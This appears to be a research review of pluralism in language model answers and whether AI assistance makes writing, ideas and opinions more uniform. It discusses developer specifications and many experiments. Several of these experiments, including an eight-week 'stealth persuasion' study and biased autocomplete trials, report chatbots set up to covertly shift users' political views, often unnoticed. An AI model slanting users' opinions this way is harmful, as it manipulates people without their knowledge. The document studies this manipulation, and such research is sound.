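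An Overton answer could instead include the percentages, so that every user learns what people think and how many think it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest something similar as a remedy for false balance, but warn that language models have difficulty expressing how certain or well supported an answer is. Meister and colleagues found that models describe a distribution better than they sample from it, which is mildly encouraging for this approach.

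Any target percentages depend on which population is chosen. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general product such as ChatGPT. For many open-ended questions, nobody has measured what share of people hold each view. A national figure can also hide large errors. Suppose half the imaginary country lives in cities, where opinion splits 40/50/10, and half in the countryside, where it splits 80/10/10. A model that swapped the two groups' splits would still match the national 60/30/10, but 40% of its answers for each group would be wrong. Wu and Bodhwani use a similar example to argue that a claim about groups needs data on groups. However, smaller groups have fewer respondents, which makes their shares less reliable.

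Steerable models risk stereotyping people. If a user asks for the view of "a rural voter", the model has to guess that voter's opinions from the label, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe. Specifying a value, such as equal influence, is safer than specifying a kind of person. Examples of someone's own answers, as in Spectrum Tuning, are even more informative, but a system that has them can also tailor its opinions to that person.

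Suppose a chatbot learned every citizen's position on compulsory voting and always argued for it. Its answers across the country would split 60/30/10, so it would pass the distributional test. Each answer would reflect the user's perspective, so it would pass the steerable test too. Yet nobody would meet an opposing argument. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a separate goal for this kind of reason, since predicting what one person prefers doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many. It matters a great deal whether users choose the perspective and can ask for their opponents' best case, or the system infers a perspective for them.

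### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, lists its rules, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". The first is closest to Overton pluralism, because an objective account of a dispute has to describe the positions in it. The second is a rule for steerable pluralism. Both are user-level defaults, so users can change them with their own instructions.

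Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on explaining the character the company wants, such as being honest and thoughtful as well as helpful, than on a list of rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to make political claims without proof or to come across as conservative or liberal. The company uses training and standing instructions to encourage what it considers neutral answers. This also resembles Overton pluralism, but less closely, because an answer such as "I don't take sides on compulsory voting" is neutral without covering any positions.

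Anthropic has published a test of how evenly models treat political issues. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, places the result in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke" AI. According to The Decoder, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%. But balancing American conservative and liberal views is only one way to choose which views to represent. A model could score well on the test without ever mentioning a position that belongs to neither camp, or a view that is common in India and rare in the United States.

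Published rules also describe what a company wants its models to do, which may differ from what they actually do. In a post about the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI reported that its models followed the spec significantly better than its best system from the previous May, but still had significant room for improvement. None of the rules described here calls for a model to vary its own position to match a population.

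## Whether uniform answers make people more alike

If every chatbot argued for position A on compulsory voting, the country could still be split 60/30/10. The split would change only if citizens first repeated the argument and then came to believe it. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), an opinion article, argues that people now reason together with models, so much of human thinking risks moving "outside the individual mind". Experiments support a weaker conclusion, and the evidence differs for people's writing style, their ideas and their opinions.

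### Writing style

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, analysed more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. The researchers scored each text for the complexity of its writing and measured how much the scores varied.

One part of the study follows stories on Reddit, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2018 onwards. In all three collections, the trend in variance turned downwards or became steeper after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The effect is inferred from timing, so other changes after that date could have contributed. The abstracts were already becoming more alike before ChatGPT. The researchers also tested whether the amount of AI-written text helps to predict later falls in variance. It did for the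 stories and abstracts but not for the news articles. The test on stories is fragile because it uses the previous 20 months to predict each month, and only two years of data follow the release.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which three models rewrote 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The table shows how the variance of writing complexity changed.

| Model | Abstracts, rephrased | Stories, rephrased | Abstracts, grammar corrected | Stories, grammar corrected |
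|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −16% | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −31% | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | −50% | +23% | −24% |

The study's headline figure, a fall of 21–50%, matches the statistically significant results for rephrasing. Gemini's 16% fall and Llama's 23% rise were not significant on the main test. No human users took part, so the experiment shows what happens to a text when its writer accepts a model's version unchanged, but not whether people who use models start to write alike without the model's help.

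The rewritten texts largely kept their content, with an embedding similarity to the originals above 0.95 in 87% of cases. But embeddings can place opposite positions close together, so this check could miss a small change of stance. Sourati and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict an author's political party from the original text. The classifiers' F1 score fell from 0.66 on the originals to 0.59 on the rewrites, compared with 0.49 for guessing, and they more often mistook Republicans for Democrats. The rewriting had therefore removed or changed some signs of political identity, whether in style or in substance.

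People who ask a model for more than polishing may also change what they say. According to an NBC News report quoted in the blog post *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds*, heavy users' answers differed significantly in meaning from those of people who used models little or not at all.

### Ideas

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 293 people were asked to write an eight-sentence story for young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had received help. They rated stories from the five-idea group 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful, meaning more suitable for readers and publishers, than stories by unaided writers.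 Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the rest of its group was 0.87 points higher with one AI idea and 0.72 points higher with up to five. The scores of unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range.

Later studies mostly agree. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing people working with AI to people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that work made with AI was more alike, with an average effect of d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work is more typical of its group than an unaided work is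 of its own about 59% of the time, against 50% if AI made no difference. The effect was strongest when people were solving a defined problem, such as improving public transport.

In some of the 19 studies, people did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas were still more alike. This is the most direct evidence that the people had changed as well as their texts. But it comes from only a few studies, and the researchers called it preliminary in an interview for Dolan (2026), *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*.

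Whether alignment causes the similarity is a separate question. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had 38 writers produce 300 essays on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote three essays: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with the aligned model InstructGPT. Whenever the writer asked, the model suggested five continuations. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model, and each model wrote about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

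| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |

Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. Its five suggestions resembled one another nearly twice as much as GPT-3's did. The passages people wrote themselves were no more alike than usual, at least within one session. This is good evidence that help from a model does not have to reduce variety and that tuning can determine whether it does, but it comes from one pair of models that are now old. De Rooij and Biskjaer's analysis supports the general finding that assisted work is more alike, but it doesn't repeat the comparison between a base model and a tuned one.

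### Opinions

A model can change many people's minds without making them more alike. Suppose 60% of a country's citizens hold position A, 30% hold B and 10% hold C, and a chatbot persuades a tenth of those who disagree with it. If it argues for A, the split becomes 64/27/9 and the effective number of positions falls from about 2.5 to 2.4. If it argues for C, the split becomes 54/27/19 and the effective number rises to 2.7. A shared slant therefore reduces variety when it favours the majority, but increases it at first when it favours a small minority.

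Most experiments measure only whether a biased model changes people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced their opinions, and most of them did not notice its bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

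A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested 2,582 people in two experiments. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that suggestions in favour of standardised tests moved users' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions moved even among the users, about 30%, who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list moved opinions less. In the second experiment, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, warning people about the bias did not help. The researchers measured only short-term effects.

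Some persuasion lasts longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked about politics with models instructed to persuade them. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the immediate effect remained.

Participants in these experiments always see the slanted text, but people in ordinary use might not. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 Americans to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever it could bring up the topic naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard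 deviations, or about half a point.

The result is weak partly because the chatbot raised the topic in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned. But even for users who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark apparently persuades people much less than a conversation about the topic. In a side test where the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, a favourable slant moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

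A model's default position on a topic matters most to people who ask about it, and few do. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before national elections, which found that about 0.5% concerned elections or voting. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks.

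The best way to test whether people become more alike is to measure the spread of their opinions. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) did this in *DeliberationBench* with 4,088 Americans, most of whom discussed policy proposals with one of six models for about ten minutes, while the rest talked to a model about travel. The models were not told to persuade anyone, but 44% of those who discussed policy said their views had changed. The standard deviation of their opinions rose by about 0.1 on a 0-to-10 scale, though not significantly more than in the travel group, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink.

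The researchers compared these results with earlier *deliberative polls*, in which citizens read balanced material, question experts and debate each other. Talking with the models moved average opinion in similar directions, but the human debates also brought people's views closer together, reducing the standard deviation by 0.13. So a process that most people consider healthy can make views converge, and talking with similar models doesn't necessarily do so.

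Whether the model agrees with the user may also matter. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that agreed. The study had only 83 participants, so these figures are rough.

### Individual benefit and collective loss

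Suppose 30 students write about compulsory voting, and a model suggests to each of them that fines for not voting fall hardest on the poor. Each essay may improve, because few of the students would have thought of this argument, but the essays as a group become less varied. Their agreement is also weak evidence that the argument is a good one, because the students didn't arrive at it independently, just as a Condorcet majority is weaker evidence when voters copy each other.

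A student who refuses the suggestion gets a worse essay and hardly changes how similar the essays are overall. Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma, and University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* quotes their warning that better ratings give writers a reason to use AI more. But part of the individual benefit may disappear as more people use the same model, because novelty depends on what readers have already seen. Each evaluator in the experiment read only six stories, so the ratings may not reflect this effect.

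Users can offset some of the loss by asking different questions. A student who mentions a grandmother once barred from voting will get different suggestions from one who types only the essay title. Asking for more ideas helps less, since stories were nearly as alike when writers could get five ideas as when they could get one.

People's writing seems to stay more varied when they do more of the work themselves. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, people wrote two thirds of the text, which limited the effect of InstructGPT's repetitive suggestions. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that when AI did more of the creative work, stories drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime. Each story also mixed more genres, so a single story could look more varied while the collection lost personal material. Editing protects opinions less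 reliably, because biased suggestions influenced even people who rejected them.

Competing models can preserve diversity of opinion if their answers differ. Suppose citizens are split evenly among four models and adopt the position their model gives. Each model always gives the same position, chosen independently at random in proportion to how common each position is in the country. Two random citizens would then agree about 60% of the time (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.46), compared with 100% if everyone used one model and 46% if everyone decided alone. If all four models gave answer A, competition would preserve no diversity. Existing models often give similar answers, and Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between six models' effects on opinion.

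### The share due to single references

None of these experiments varied the number of reference answers, so we don't know how much of the effect on people comes from single-reference training. Padmakumar and He's results give a rough upper limit for their essays. Similarity was 0.012 higher among essays written with InstructGPT than among unaided essays, and 0.008 higher than among essays written with GPT-3. Taken at face value, the 0.008 reflects every difference between the two models, including demonstrations, preference training and any differences in pretraining, so single references would account for an unknown part of it. Measuring that part would require repeating the experiment with models that differ only in their number of references.

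The opinion experiments provide even less evidence about training. In nearly all of them, the slant came from researchers' instructions to the model, and a company could give the same instructions to a model trained on any number of reference answers.
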